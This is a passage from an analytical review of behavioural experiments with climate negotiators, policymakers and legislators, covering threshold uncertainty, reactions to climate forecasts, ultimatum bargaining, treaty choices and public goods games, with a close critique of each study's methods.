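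The survey also recorded respondents' opinions about the parties' positions, not the positions themselves. A respondent who believes that states always act out of self-interest will expect them to support rules that cost them little, whether they do or not. The 230 respondents lived in much the same regions as the people Lange and colleagues had contacted, but where people live is weak evidence of their views on fairness.

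*On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the paper by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, reports that respondents saw self-interest in the positions of the United States, Russia and the developing countries. They thought the EU chose its arguments out of fairness and to help the talks along, even though those arguments also suited its interests. Respondents thought, for instance, that the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries from cuts, which would have cost the EU much less than it would have cost the United States or Russia.

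Respondents were more likely to give favourable reasons for a party's position if the party was their own region or supported the rule they preferred. More than a third of respondents lived in the EU, about 4% in the United States and fewer than 1% in Russia.

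## Negotiators at the 2015 Paris conference and climate forecasts

Negotiators' offers depend on what they believe about the danger as well as on what they think is fair. In the collective-risk game, the experimenter tells players the target and the risk, so they don't have to form such beliefs. Delegates at climate talks rely on scientists, who can only give them a range, and they may not accept what the scientists say.

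### A threshold nobody can locate

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, without mentioning climate change. Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a joint project. Ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15, so each player's fair share was 15 chips.

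Each player first proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They then bought their chips in a single round, after five practice rounds with changing groups.

In some groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, and in others still, both were uncertain. A computerized spinning wheel set the uncertain values after the players had made their decisions.

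When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it, and knowing the size of the loss made little difference. In both groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the players did not know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had a chance of at most 20%, and all four incurred the loss when the wheel was spun.

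The incentives explain much of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who also buys 15 ends up with €12.50, while one who buys none ends up with €2.75.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each player, and the direct return adds €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it, although it's worth €2 to the group.

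A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. If the range is R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth its price to a selfish player as long as

0.05 + 15 / R ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this limit by adding three narrower ranges, with 100 new students in each, to two of the conditions from the earlier experiment. The table shows the averages for each group of ten.

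| Threshold lies | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

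Behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted. With a range of 10 chips, the six groups that weren't sure to avoid the loss had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20 chips, no group had any chance of avoiding the loss, and the highest purchase by a group was 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range.

Pledges also became less reliable as the range widened. Players with a known threshold mostly pledged what they meant to buy. Those facing a wide range said afterwards that they had used their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to buy more.

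The theory was less accurate about amounts. It predicts that selfish players facing a wide range will buy nothing, but players facing the widest range most often bought the ten cheap chips, which let them contribute something for only €1.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries would very likely agree on a safe target and keep their promises if scientists could locate the threshold for catastrophic climate change. Students playing one round for money are weak evidence for so strong a conclusion. Success was also cheap in their game, because the fair share cost €6 and prevented a loss of €15. In the 2008 experiment, where the fair share cost as much as it protected, knowing the target wasn't always enough to reach it.

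Nearly all the evidence on this point comes from students. Barrett and Dannenberg list 20 earlier experiments on related games, and 19 of them used students.

The students also had no reason to doubt the range, since they could watch the wheel spin. Suppose scientists narrow a range of 100–200 to 145–155, and some players accept the new range while others stick to the old one. An expensive chip is worth €1.55 to a selfish player who accepts the new range and €0.20 to one who doesn't, so better science changes what these players are willing to pay only if they believe it.

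### Asking policymakers for probabilities

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how far people at climate talks accept a forecast. They interviewed 217 policymakers, including eight heads of delegation, from more than 100 countries at COP21, the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015.

Each interview had three steps:

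1. The policymakers assumed that every country would carry out its pledge to limit emissions. They then gave the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C by 2100, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.
2. The researchers showed them a possible path for global emissions, which stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and a chart of the warming that 30 climate models projected for that path.
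3. The policymakers filled in the same table of probabilities again, this time taking the emissions path as given.

Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the models' projections, with a line at the average. One chart had nothing else, another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

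Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so Bosetti and colleagues rescaled the answers. For example, answers of 20%, 60%, 40% and 10% add up to 130%, and become about 15%, 46%, 31% and 8% after rescaling. The main results were similar without rescaling.

In May 2016, several months after the Paris conference had ended in an agreement, the researchers repeated the key parts of the experiment in Rotterdam with business students from seven European schools. The students had spent months preparing to play national delegates in a simulated climate negotiation, so they knew far more about the subject than most students in experiments do.

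The article's main text gives 140 students, but the methods section gives 113, which fits the number of answers in the statistical analysis. The text also describes more than half of the policymakers as negotiators, while a supplementary table lists 104 out of 217, or 48%.

The journal's page for *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts* lists a corrigendum dated 5 April 2017. The page's change history shows only a 2 March correction to authors' names in two references, so it is unclear from the page whether the corrigendum affected any results.

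### What they believed before and after

The policymakers thought warming of 2–3°C was the most likely outcome, followed closely by 3–4°C. Half of them put the chance of staying below 2°C at 8% or less, although the conference ended with an agreement to keep warming "well below 2°C". Negotiators, other policymakers and students started with similar beliefs.

Beliefs differed more between countries. Policymakers from climate-vulnerable countries and emerging economies put the probability of 2–3°C of warming about 14 percentage points lower than policymakers from rich countries did. They put the probability of more than 4°C of warming 7 to 10 points higher.

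Most of the policymakers changed their answers in response to the forecast, but not by much. About 19% adopted it almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% didn't change any of their four answers.

Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of answers by squaring the difference in each of the four temperature ranges, adding the squares and taking the square root. Two people who differ by 20 percentage points in two of the ranges and agree on the other two are about 0.28 apart. The policymakers' first answers were 0.41 from the forecast on average. Their second answers were 0.32 from the forecast and only 0.21 from their first answers.

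The policymakers changed their answers by 0.21 but came only 0.09 closer to the forecast. If they had all moved straight towards it, the remaining distance would have been 0.20. Some of the other movement may be noise in how people fill in a table of probabilities.

| | Policymakers in Paris | Students in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| People | 217 | 113 |
| Average age | 42 | 25 |
| Median confidence in first answers (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |
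| Adopted the forecast almost exactly | 19% | 25% |
| Change in the chance of moving closer when the chart showed every model | +16 percentage points | About 0 |

The gap between 19% and 25% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size (p is about 0.2). The statistical analysis uses all four answers from each person and provides stronger evidence that the two groups differed. Among people who saw the plainest chart, students were 21 percentage points more likely than policymakers to move closer to the forecast in any given temperature range (standard error 7).

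Negotiators stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers. In any given range, they were 13 percentage points less likely to move closer to it (standard error 5). Bosetti and colleagues call this result robust, but it's weaker when they combine the four ranges into a single measure. On the rescaled answers, the difference in overall distance is significant only at the 10% level, and it isn't significant after they control for age, gender and other characteristics. On the original answers, it is significant at the 5% level with or without these controls.

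The chart showing every model made policymakers 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecast in a given range (standard error 6). The chart showing only the outlying models made no difference. Policymakers found all three charts about equally credible.

With the full set of dots, the gap between policymakers and students shrank from 21 points to about 5. The dots had no measurable effect on the students, perhaps because more students than policymakers moved closer without them.

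The students and policymakers started with similar beliefs, but the effect of the charts doesn't seem to carry over from one group to the other. Someone who had tested the charts only on the students would have expected the choice of chart not to matter in Paris. The finding is fragile, however, because the dots didn't significantly improve other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecast, and the difference between how the two groups reacted to them is significant only at the 10% level.

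### Three explanations

Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information about the models should simply adopt the forecast. That standard is a little strict, because the spread of 30 models isn't quite the same as the probability of each outcome, and someone who suspects that the models share errors has reason to give more weight to outcomes outside the box. But these objections don't explain why negotiators moved less than other people, so the researchers offer three other explanations.

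People who trust their own judgment take less advice, but differences in confidence don't seem to fully explain the results. Policymakers were more confident than students (p = 0.02), and among policymakers who weren't negotiators, the more confident ones stayed further from the forecast. But negotiators were no more confident than other policymakers (p = 0.82), and their distance from the forecast didn't depend on their confidence. Even negotiators who were unsure of their first answers stayed further from the forecast than unsure students did.

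Loyalty to their country's position in the talks may make negotiators hesitate, consciously or not, to give probabilities that conflict with it, and their first answers may already reflect that position. If so, they would stay close to their first answers however confident they were, which is what happened.

The results by country give less support to loyalty as the explanation. Negotiators from vulnerable countries, emerging economies and the largest emitters stayed no further from the forecast than other policymakers from similar countries. The extra distance appeared among negotiators from the remaining countries, mostly rich ones. If loyalty were the cause, the largest emitters' negotiators might be expected to show it too, since their countries have the most at stake in the talks. But splitting 217 people into so many types leaves few in each, and the other officials may also have felt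 bound by their country's position.

A direct test would compare each person's answers with the official position of their country. Bosetti and colleagues did not measure those positions.

The researchers told participants to take the emissions path as given, but some may instead have estimated how much warming they expected overall. Suppose a delegate accepts a forecast that gives a 70% chance of 2–3°C of warming if emissions stay constant. She thinks there is a 50% chance that emissions will stay constant, and a 20% chance of 2–3°C if they don't. She should answer 70%, but if she includes her doubts about emissions, she will say 45% and appear to reject a forecast she accepts.

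If this explanation is right, people who know more about emissions policy should stay further from the forecast, which fits the gaps between policymakers and students and between negotiators and others. The distance should also shrink when the interviewer asks separately how likely the emissions path is. The researchers didn't ask this, and they say future work will have to separate the three explanations.

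More informative charts might help people who don't trust the forecast, but a negotiator who privately accepts it and reports something else already has the information. More climate science also can't resolve a delegate's doubt that countries will limit their emissions.

The experiment also measured only beliefs. Nobody in Paris or Rotterdam contributed money or agreed to cut emissions as part of it, so the results can't show whether a negotiator who adopts a forecast also offers more. The forecast was about how much the world will warm, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players were unsure how much effort would be enough to avoid a loss. Better forecasts might reduce that uncertainty for negotiators too, but the Paris interviews didn't test this.

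### What negotiators expect from the talks

Negotiators also need beliefs about one another, because a government has reason to care whether others will keep their pledges.

Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017), in *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*, surveyed people's expectations in the months before the Paris conference. They e-mailed about 10,000 people and received 656 usable answers from more than 130 countries. The response rate was 5% among people who had been on national delegations and 22% among authors and reviewers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

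Some questions required a general judgement, such as whether the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had been a success, and respondents chose their own criteria. Others were specific enough to check against later events, such as whether countries would fulfil their pledges or whether the pledges would keep warming below 2°C.

Respondents were more optimistic in their general judgments than on specific questions. About half of them considered the climate conferences useful, according to idw's *Studie*, a German press release on the survey. According to its headline, negotiators and scientists question the success of the Paris Agreement, but they answered the survey before the agreement existed, and their doubts were about the pledges it was later based on.

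People who had attended more conferences as national delegates gave more favourable general judgements. The table shows how much each additional conference changed the chance of an optimistic answer, after controlling for respondents' region, profession and other characteristics.

| Question | Change per additional conference |
|---|---|
| Was the Kyoto Protocol a success? | +9.2 points |
| Will the new agreement attract enough participation? | +4.5 points |
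| Will it be effective overall? | +2.0 points (10% level) |
| Are the conferences useful, apart from their official results? | +2.3 points |
| Will it be strict enough? | No clear change |
| Will countries fulfil their pledges? | +2.4 points |
| Will they make their pledges more ambitious? | No clear change |
| Will the current pledges meet the 2°C target? | −2.1 points |
| Will more ambitious pledges meet it? | No clear change |

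The last question about the current pledges is the closest to the one in the Paris interviews. Experienced delegates were, if anything, more pessimistic on that question, even though they had a higher opinion of the talks in general.

Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that people who take part in negotiations judge them favourably because they share responsibility for the result. This bias can have more influence on general verdicts, where respondents choose their own criteria, which would explain why experience had more effect on those verdicts. But experienced delegates also have access to confidential information and know how far the other side has moved over the years, so their more favourable view may be better informed.

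Optimists may also stay in the talks while pessimists leave. The researchers tested this by comparing delegates who had attended two or three conferences and were still attending with delegates who had attended as many but had stopped. Those still attending were about 21 points more likely to believe that countries would fulfil their pledges and 17 points more likely to believe the pledges would meet the 2°C target. Each comparison includes roughly 100 to 120 people.

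Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that involvement makes people more optimistic and that optimists stay involved. The evidence that involvement changes people's views is weaker, because each person took the survey only once. If pessimists drop out early, those who have attended many conferences will be more optimistic even if nobody changes their mind. Following the same delegates over several years would show whether their views change or the pessimists leave.

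The low response rate may also have skewed these results, since people who had given up on the talks may have ignored an e-mail about them. Respondents came from much the same regions as those who didn't reply, and people who abandoned the survey partway answered 20 of 21 questions much as those who finished it did. But the people who abandoned it had opened the questionnaire, so their answers are weak evidence about the great majority who never did.

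### Later studies of climate delegates

Researchers have continued to recruit delegates at or after climate conferences, but have mostly asked them about policy options. *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry and colleagues, 2024) reports delegates' views on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Linköping University (2026) describes a survey experiment with government delegates and observers who had attended COP29 in Baku in November 2024. The researchers wanted to find out which reforms of the UN talks could win support in different parts of the world.

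In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary what they describe to each respondent and compare the answers. This can show which features of a reform affect delegates' support for it. But a delegate can support a reform in a questionnaire without having to defend it at home or give up anything in return.

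## Policymakers in bargaining games and treaty choices

A responder who refuses an offer in an ultimatum game gives up money, so the game can show whether policymakers will pay to avoid a deal they dislike. The climate negotiators who chose between fixed sums had no proposer whose offer they could refuse, and those who filled in questionnaires had no money at stake.

LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, ran the game with 102 American leaders. They wanted to know whether experienced policymakers are as rational and self-interested as models of international bargaining usually assume.

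### The leaders and the game

Of the 102 leaders, 67 came from government, including former members of the House of Representatives and officials from the State Department and the Treasury. Another 27 were senior company strategists, and eight worked for think tanks or non-governmental organisations. Their average age was 51, and 76% were men. The researchers found them through professional networks, directories and conference attendance lists, and they give no response rate. They report that the leaders had an average of 21 years of high-level negotiating experience, but they asked people how long they had worked in their current field, not how long they had negotiated at a high level.

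LeVeck and colleagues compared the leaders with 132 students in San Diego and 1,007 people from an online job marketplace. Everyone played for a $100 prize against anonymous members of their own group. According to the instructions in the supplementary appendix, each person first made an offer, then accepted or rejected an offer that an earlier participant had made, and finally stated the lowest offer they would accept. The analysis uses the first and third decisions.

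The proposer can't see the responder's minimum, so setting a high minimum can't raise the offer. The minimum matters only when the offer falls below it, and then the responder loses the whole offer.

| | Students | Online workers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $38.70 | $42.95 | $43.05 |
| Average minimum | $24.51 | $26.76 | $30.64 |

The leaders' minimum was significantly higher than the students' (p = 0.008) and the online workers' (p < 0.04). The claim that leaders are more likely to reject low offers is based on these stated minimums. For example, someone with the online workers' average minimum would accept an offer of $28, but someone with the leaders' average minimum would reject it.

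The leaders also offered more than the students (p = 0.04), but only 10 cents more than the online workers. LeVeck and colleagues suggest that leaders offer more because they expect other leaders to demand more. The online workers offered almost as much without facing higher demands, which the researchers attribute to the workers being unsure what strangers would accept.

### How little a refusal cost

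The researchers paid out only one game, drawn at random at the end of the study. With about 100 leaders playing three games each, a stated minimum had less than a 1 in 100 chance of affecting anyone's earnings. Refusing $30 therefore cost a leader less than 30 cents on average.

The students played under the same rule, so the low cost alone can't explain the gap between the two groups. But $100 means less to richer people. Of the 92 leaders who reported their income, 62 earned at least $200,000 a year, while more than half of the online workers earned less than $55,000.

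LeVeck and colleagues found no significant link between income and minimums in either group after controlling for age. This is a weak test among the leaders because two thirds of them were in the same top income bracket, so wealth could still explain part of the gap.

### Patience and strategic reasoning

The leaders' high minimums are puzzling because the leaders scored higher on two traits that go with *lower* minimums.

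One trait is patience, which the researchers measured with 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days. The larger sum rose from $100.17 to $123.07, and the researchers counted how often each participant chose to wait.

The other is strategic reasoning, which they measured with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the group's average times a multiplier such as 2/3. With that multiplier, someone who thinks the others guess at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22. The researchers ran six such games with different multipliers and sorted players into those who seemed to guess at random (level 0), those who thought one step ahead (level 1) and those who thought two steps ahead (level 2).

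| | Students | Online workers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of choices to wait, out of 20 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Extra money for which a person with this average would wait a month | About $8 | About $12 | About $2 |
| Level 0 | 53% | 52% | 22% |
| Level 1 | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Level 2 | 7% | 3% | 18% |

The leaders' advantage in reasoning may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The leaders knew they were playing other leaders, and people think further ahead when they expect sharp opponents.

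Among students and leaders combined, level 1 players stated minimums about $6 lower than level 0 players, and level 2 players about $10 lower. More patient people also stated lower minimums. Based on these traits alone, leaders should have accepted worse offers than students did. When LeVeck and colleagues control for both traits, the gap between leaders' and students' minimums grows from about $6 to about $11.

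### Experience or age

Leaders with more years in their field made higher offers and set a higher minimum for the offers they would accept. LeVeck and colleagues think this explains the puzzle, either because leaders learn to demand more or because people who demand more are more likely to rise and stay.

Experience and age were closely correlated (r = 0.84), so they are hard to separate. The researchers therefore checked whether minimums also rose with age among the online workers, who had no such careers. The table shows minimums calculated from their estimates.

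| Age | Leaders' minimum | Online workers' minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $19 | $26 |
| 60 | $36 | $29 |

The rise was much steeper among leaders, so growing older can't explain all of it. Only the older leaders seem to have been unusually demanding, but the row for age 30 is a rough guide because few leaders were close to that age.

This comparison doesn't show that experience changes how anyone bargains. The researchers observed each leader only once, so a 60-year-old may have been just as demanding at 30. Older leaders may also hold more senior posts or be richer. When LeVeck and colleagues add income to the analysis, the rise with age among leaders shrinks by about a quarter and is only borderline significant.

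They also report that the gap between leaders and students disappears once they control for age. In one version it reverses, with leaders' minimums about $13 lower than students'. But that adjustment estimates how a leader of about 20 would have played, and the sample had no leaders that young.

### Why leaders refuse

LeVeck and colleagues interpret the high minimums as a sign that leaders want equitable deals, but the same behaviour could come from spite or from a habit of treating an even split as the standard deal. They acknowledge that other researchers have found no link between refusing low offers and generosity in other games.

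The leaders seem to mind a poor offer more than the climate negotiators minded a poor division of money. In the model used to measure the negotiators' inequality aversion, a person who refuses anything below $31 out of $100 has an alpha of about 0.8, roughly twice the negotiators' average. The difference fits the suspicion that the negotiators' alpha was low because nobody had made them an offer, but it could also arise because the two samples were different people.

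LeVeck and colleagues apply their result to climate talks, where poorer countries have held out for terms they consider fair although almost any agreement would leave them better off than none. But self-interest can also explain why they hold out. A country that rejects a draft treaty may get a better one next year, while a responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game gets nothing. Holding out in real talks is therefore weaker evidence of a concern for fairness than refusing money in the laboratory.

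### Sitting politicians in five countries

For *How Do Politicians Bargain?* (*American Political Science Review*, 2023), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues had 1,109 sitting politicians play the ultimatum game. The sample included 237 legislators from Belgium, 77 from Canada, 74 from Germany and 96 from Switzerland. The other 625 were American, mostly local and county officials.

The politicians imagined dividing 1,000 euros, dollars or francs with another person, because paying them real money would have been ethically questionable and in some places possibly illegal. Each politician proposed a split and stated the smallest share they would accept, in random order. The researchers randomly varied whether the other person was a citizen or a fellow politician, and whether that person belonged to (or supported) the politician's own party or a rival one.

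| The other person | Average offer out of 1,000 | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, own party | 643 | 171 |
| Citizen, rival party | 527 | 276 |
| Fellow politician, own party | 505 | 294 |
| Fellow politician, rival party | 449 | 343 |

Politicians offered members and supporters of their own party about 8.5 percentage points more than they offered rivals, and demanded about 7.5 points less from their own side. This held in all five countries. Fewer than 4% of the American legislators invited took part, so they may not be representative, but the result also held in Belgium, where most of those invited took part.

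The effect of party was about twice as large with citizens as with fellow politicians. Sheffer and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it only approaches statistical significance for offers and isn't significant for minimums.

Deals seemed most likely to fail between politicians from rival parties, where the average offer was only about 106 above the average minimum they would accept. Between politicians of the same party, the margin was 211. German politicians facing a rival, whether a citizen or another politician, offered 448 on average and demanded at least 422 on average, so many of their offers would probably have failed. These German averages are imprecise because the whole study included only 74 Germans.

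At first sight, the results support only half of LeVeck and colleagues' findings. The politicians offered an average of 54% of the money, compared with 40% to 43% in reviews of experiments with ordinary people. Their minimums averaged about 25% to 30%, which Sheffer and colleagues consider in line with how citizens play.

But about half of the politicians faced a citizen, and they may have been lenient because politicians need citizens' votes. LeVeck's leaders faced only other leaders. In the most comparable condition, where politicians faced colleagues, the politicians' minimums averaged about 32%, close to the leaders' 31%.

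That is still weak confirmation, because Sheffer and colleagues had no citizens play the same version of the game. In four of the five countries, the politicians answered in face-to-face interviews, where offering a citizen most of an imaginary €1,000 is an easy way to look generous. Without a comparison group, it's also unclear whether students would favour their own side as strongly, so the study can't test whether effects found in students carry over to politicians.

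### Choosing a treaty

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, asked 509 students and 92 American policy leaders whom they would invite to an imaginary trade agreement and whether they would join it. The leaders seem to be largely the same people who played the ultimatum game, since the two studies came from the same laboratory and describe very similar samples. The studies therefore don't provide two independent checks on how leaders behave.

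In the first decision, participants chose how many countries to invite to the negotiations, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers told them that inviting more countries would bring more of world trade under the agreement, but would also complicate the bargaining and might weaken the result.

In the second, participants decided whether their country should join the treaty. A randomly chosen half read that an independent mechanism would promptly punish rule-breaking countries by taking away some of their benefits. The other half read that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. In both versions, a country gained more from joining if others joined and complied.

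Hafner-Burton and colleagues expected strategic reasoning to matter here because people who think ahead realise that their own decision affects what others do. Suppose joining costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 5 if the other side joins too. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the other side will join expects a benefit of 2.5 and stays out. Someone who realises that joining makes the other side more likely to follow, and so puts the chance at 80%, expects a benefit of 4 and joins. An enforcement clause could also lead the first person to join, for example by raising their estimate to 70% and the expected benefit to 3.5.

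The researchers measured patience and strategic reasoning with the same tasks as in the ultimatum study. Students who scored higher on either trait tended to prefer inviting more countries. The enforcement clause made students more willing to join, and strategic reasoning had about twice as large an effect.

The researchers assigned the clause at random, so they can attribute the change to it, but they couldn't randomly assign people's level of reasoning. Students who do well in the guessing game may also know more economics or be more interested in trade, which could explain some of the difference. All 509 came from political science courses or a master's programme in international relations, where some had probably studied the case for trade agreements.

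Hafner-Burton and colleagues report similar patterns among the 92 leaders, with the effect of strategic reasoning about the same size in both samples. Any estimate for the leaders is rough because there were so few of them, split between two versions of the treaty, so the researchers relied on the students for statistical precision.

If the traits work the same way in both groups, students can be a useful guide to the direction of an effect even though they aren't typical of policymakers. In the ultimatum study, 78% of leaders thought at least one step ahead, compared with 47% of students. A student sample would then underestimate how many leaders want to join the treaty but correctly show that strategic thinkers are keener to join.

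Besides patience and foresight, overconfidence may lead leaders to prefer large negotiations. According to *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, leaders are prone to it, and a person who overrates their negotiating skill may be too relaxed about adding countries. Participants didn't have to conduct the talks they chose, and the researchers acknowledge that people may decide differently when they do. To make the choices realistic, the researchers consulted trade negotiators, who agreed that neither question had an obvious answer.

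### Refusing an extortioner

Some elected representatives in the climate game used an extortionate strategy, paying less than their share. This works only if the others prefer an unequal deal to no deal, so leaders' readiness to refuse poor offers could make it fail.

The ultimatum results can be used to estimate roughly how unequal that deal could be. In the six-player game with a 90% risk, each player can expect to keep €4 if nobody pays, so anything a player keeps beyond that is a gain from reaching the target. The table compares the extortioner's gain with that of one other player when the others pay just enough to reach the target.

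| Fraction of the others' average that the extortioner pays | Extortioner pays | Each other player pays | Extortioner's gain | Each other player's gain | Other player's share of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €24.00 | €36.00 | €12.00 | 25% |
| 0.27 | €6.10 | €22.80 | €29.90 | €13.20 | 31% |
| 0.5 | €10.90 | €21.80 | €25.10 | €14.20 | 36% |
| 1 | €20.00 | €20.00 | €16.00 | €16.00 | 50% |

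If people judged this deal as they judge an ultimatum offer, a student with the average minimum of 24.5% would barely accept an extortioner who paid nothing. A leader with the average minimum of 30.6% would refuse unless the extortioner paid about €6. A politician who demanded 34%, as the average politician did from a rival colleague, would require a little over €9. Even that is less than half of the €20 fair share, so negotiators with these minimums would limit extortion but not end it.

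The averages understate the effect on a whole group, because a single refusal can cause trouble. If each of the five other players had a 10% chance of refusing, there would be a 59% chance that none did. At 20% each, that chance falls to 33%, though the remaining players could sometimes make up for one refusal.

This might help the climate if the extortioner expects refusals and so pays more from the start, but an extortioner who doesn't expect them might cause the group to fail.

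Two other differences could make leaders less willing to refuse in the climate game than in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects an ultimatum offer hurts only the proposer and themselves, but a player who lets the group miss the climate target also hurts everyone who paid a fair share. Refusing also costs about €13 at the climate deal the average leader would barely accept, compared with less than 30 cents in the leaders' ultimatum game. However, the climate game's ten rounds could make leaders more willing to refuse, because a player can hold back early as a warning and start paying again if the extortioner gives more, which isn't possible in an ultimatum game.

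The leaders and politicians also bargained with their own money, or imagined doing so. A representative who refuses a bad deal also loses money for the people they represent, who may prefer an unfair share to nothing.

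## Legislators in public goods games, and pooled comparisons of leaders with the public

Butler and Kousser (2015), in *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games*, had American state legislators play a public goods game in which someone else received the money. Students played the same game, so contribution levels and treatment effects can be compared between the two groups.

### The table fund

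The 37 legislators came from 12 western states and were attending a training course in Colorado in November 2012. States generally choose attendees they expect to become leaders. The legislators' average age was 53, and all were in their first four years in office. The 31 students came from the subject pool of a Yale University laboratory and played in April 2013.

Players sat at tables of four or five. Each table had a fund of 100 points per player, and each player took between 0 and 100 points from it. The researchers doubled whatever was left and divided it equally among everyone at the table. Taking 20 points is therefore the same as contributing 80.

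At a table of five, each point left in the fund returns 0.4 points to every player, so a selfish player takes all 100 points they can. Each player ends up with 100 points if everyone does that, and 200 if nobody takes anything.

The course's rules barred paying the legislators, so everyone in both groups played for the scholarship fund of a public university of their choice, at $1 per 100 points. Butler and Kousser compare this to a legislator acting for a district. But a player who takes 100 points instead of none gains 60 cents for their own university and costs the other four players' universities 40 cents each. Someone who wants public universities as a whole to do well should therefore take nothing, even if they don't care about cooperating.

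The legislators also had reasons to look cooperative. The course programme had announced a "budget game" about trust and cooperation, and both groups saw slides on the importance of cooperation before they played. The players weren't anonymous, and the legislators still had a day and a half of the course ahead of them, some with colleagues from their own state. Butler and Kousser warn that, because of these departures from the usual procedure, the amounts can't be compared with those in other public goods experiments.

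Each player played three pairs of games and moved to a new, randomly assigned table after each game. Half the players played each pair in the opposite order.

| What varied | Plain version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Players choose once, without discussion | Players reveal what they would take, talk for four minutes and then choose again |
| Time | One round | A coin toss after each round decides whether the same table plays another |
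| Information | Everyone learns whether the fund will triple or grow by only half | Three of the five players learn this, and the other two see that they have been left out |

### How much they took

Legislators took an average of 16.4 points over the six games, and students took 25.2. The legislators therefore contributed about 84% of their points and the students about 75%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The legislators' average includes a handful of players who took nearly all 100 points every time, which no student did.

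Butler and Kousser also found that legislators were more consistent than students. The standard deviation of a player's choices, which measures how much they varied around that player's own average, was 16.6 points for legislators and 24.7 for students, a difference significant at the 5% level. But players who take little have less room to vary. In both groups the standard deviation was about as large as the average amount taken, so legislators may have been more consistent only because they took less.

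Individual legislators also seem to have differed consistently from one another. A statistical model that gives each player their own average accounts for 53% of the variation in the legislators' choices and 38% of the variation in the students'. (The article's introduction gives 28% for the students, but the table and the later text give 38%.) Each player made only about six choices, so the model would account for roughly 16% in either group even if all players were alike. This baseline doesn't explain the gap between the groups, but the handful of legislators who always took nearly everything may explain part of it.

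### Talking and playing again

The largest difference between the groups appeared when players could talk.

| Average points taken | Legislators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 16 | 24 |
| After four minutes of talk | 12 | 9 |
| Change | −4 | −15 |

Here, neither the students' level of cooperation nor their response to talk predicted the legislators'. Without talk, students took half as much again as legislators. Talk increased cooperation nearly four times as much among students as among legislators and left the students slightly more cooperative, so which group cooperated more depended on whether the rules allowed talk.

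Butler and Kousser point out that the legislators were already cooperative, which may have made their behavior harder to change. They could have cut what they took by at most 16 points. But this can't explain the whole gap between them and the students, because talk reduced what the legislators took by only a quarter and what the students took by more than 60%.

The evidence that talk affects students and legislators differently is weaker than it first appears. Butler and Kousser estimate a significant gap of 14.5 points between the two effects (standard error 6.1), but their test assumes that the other rule changes all affected both groups equally. When they analyse each group separately, talk lowers the amount taken by 15.2 points among students and 4.1 among legislators. This gap of 11.1 points has a standard error of about 7.8, so it could be due to chance (p is about 0.15).

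They conclude that talk "was cheaper" for legislators, and that if it didn't help in a game for small donations, there is little hope that it would help when millions of dollars are at stake. The estimate for the legislators is too imprecise to support this conclusion. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 13 points, which would bring them close to full cooperation, to a rise of about 5, which would make them slightly less cooperative.

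The prospect of playing again with the same people had no clear effect on either group. In the first round of the repeated game, legislators took slightly more than in the one-round version and students took slightly less, but neither change was significant. The evidence that legislators respond less to social treatments therefore comes only from the treatment that let players talk.

### Private information

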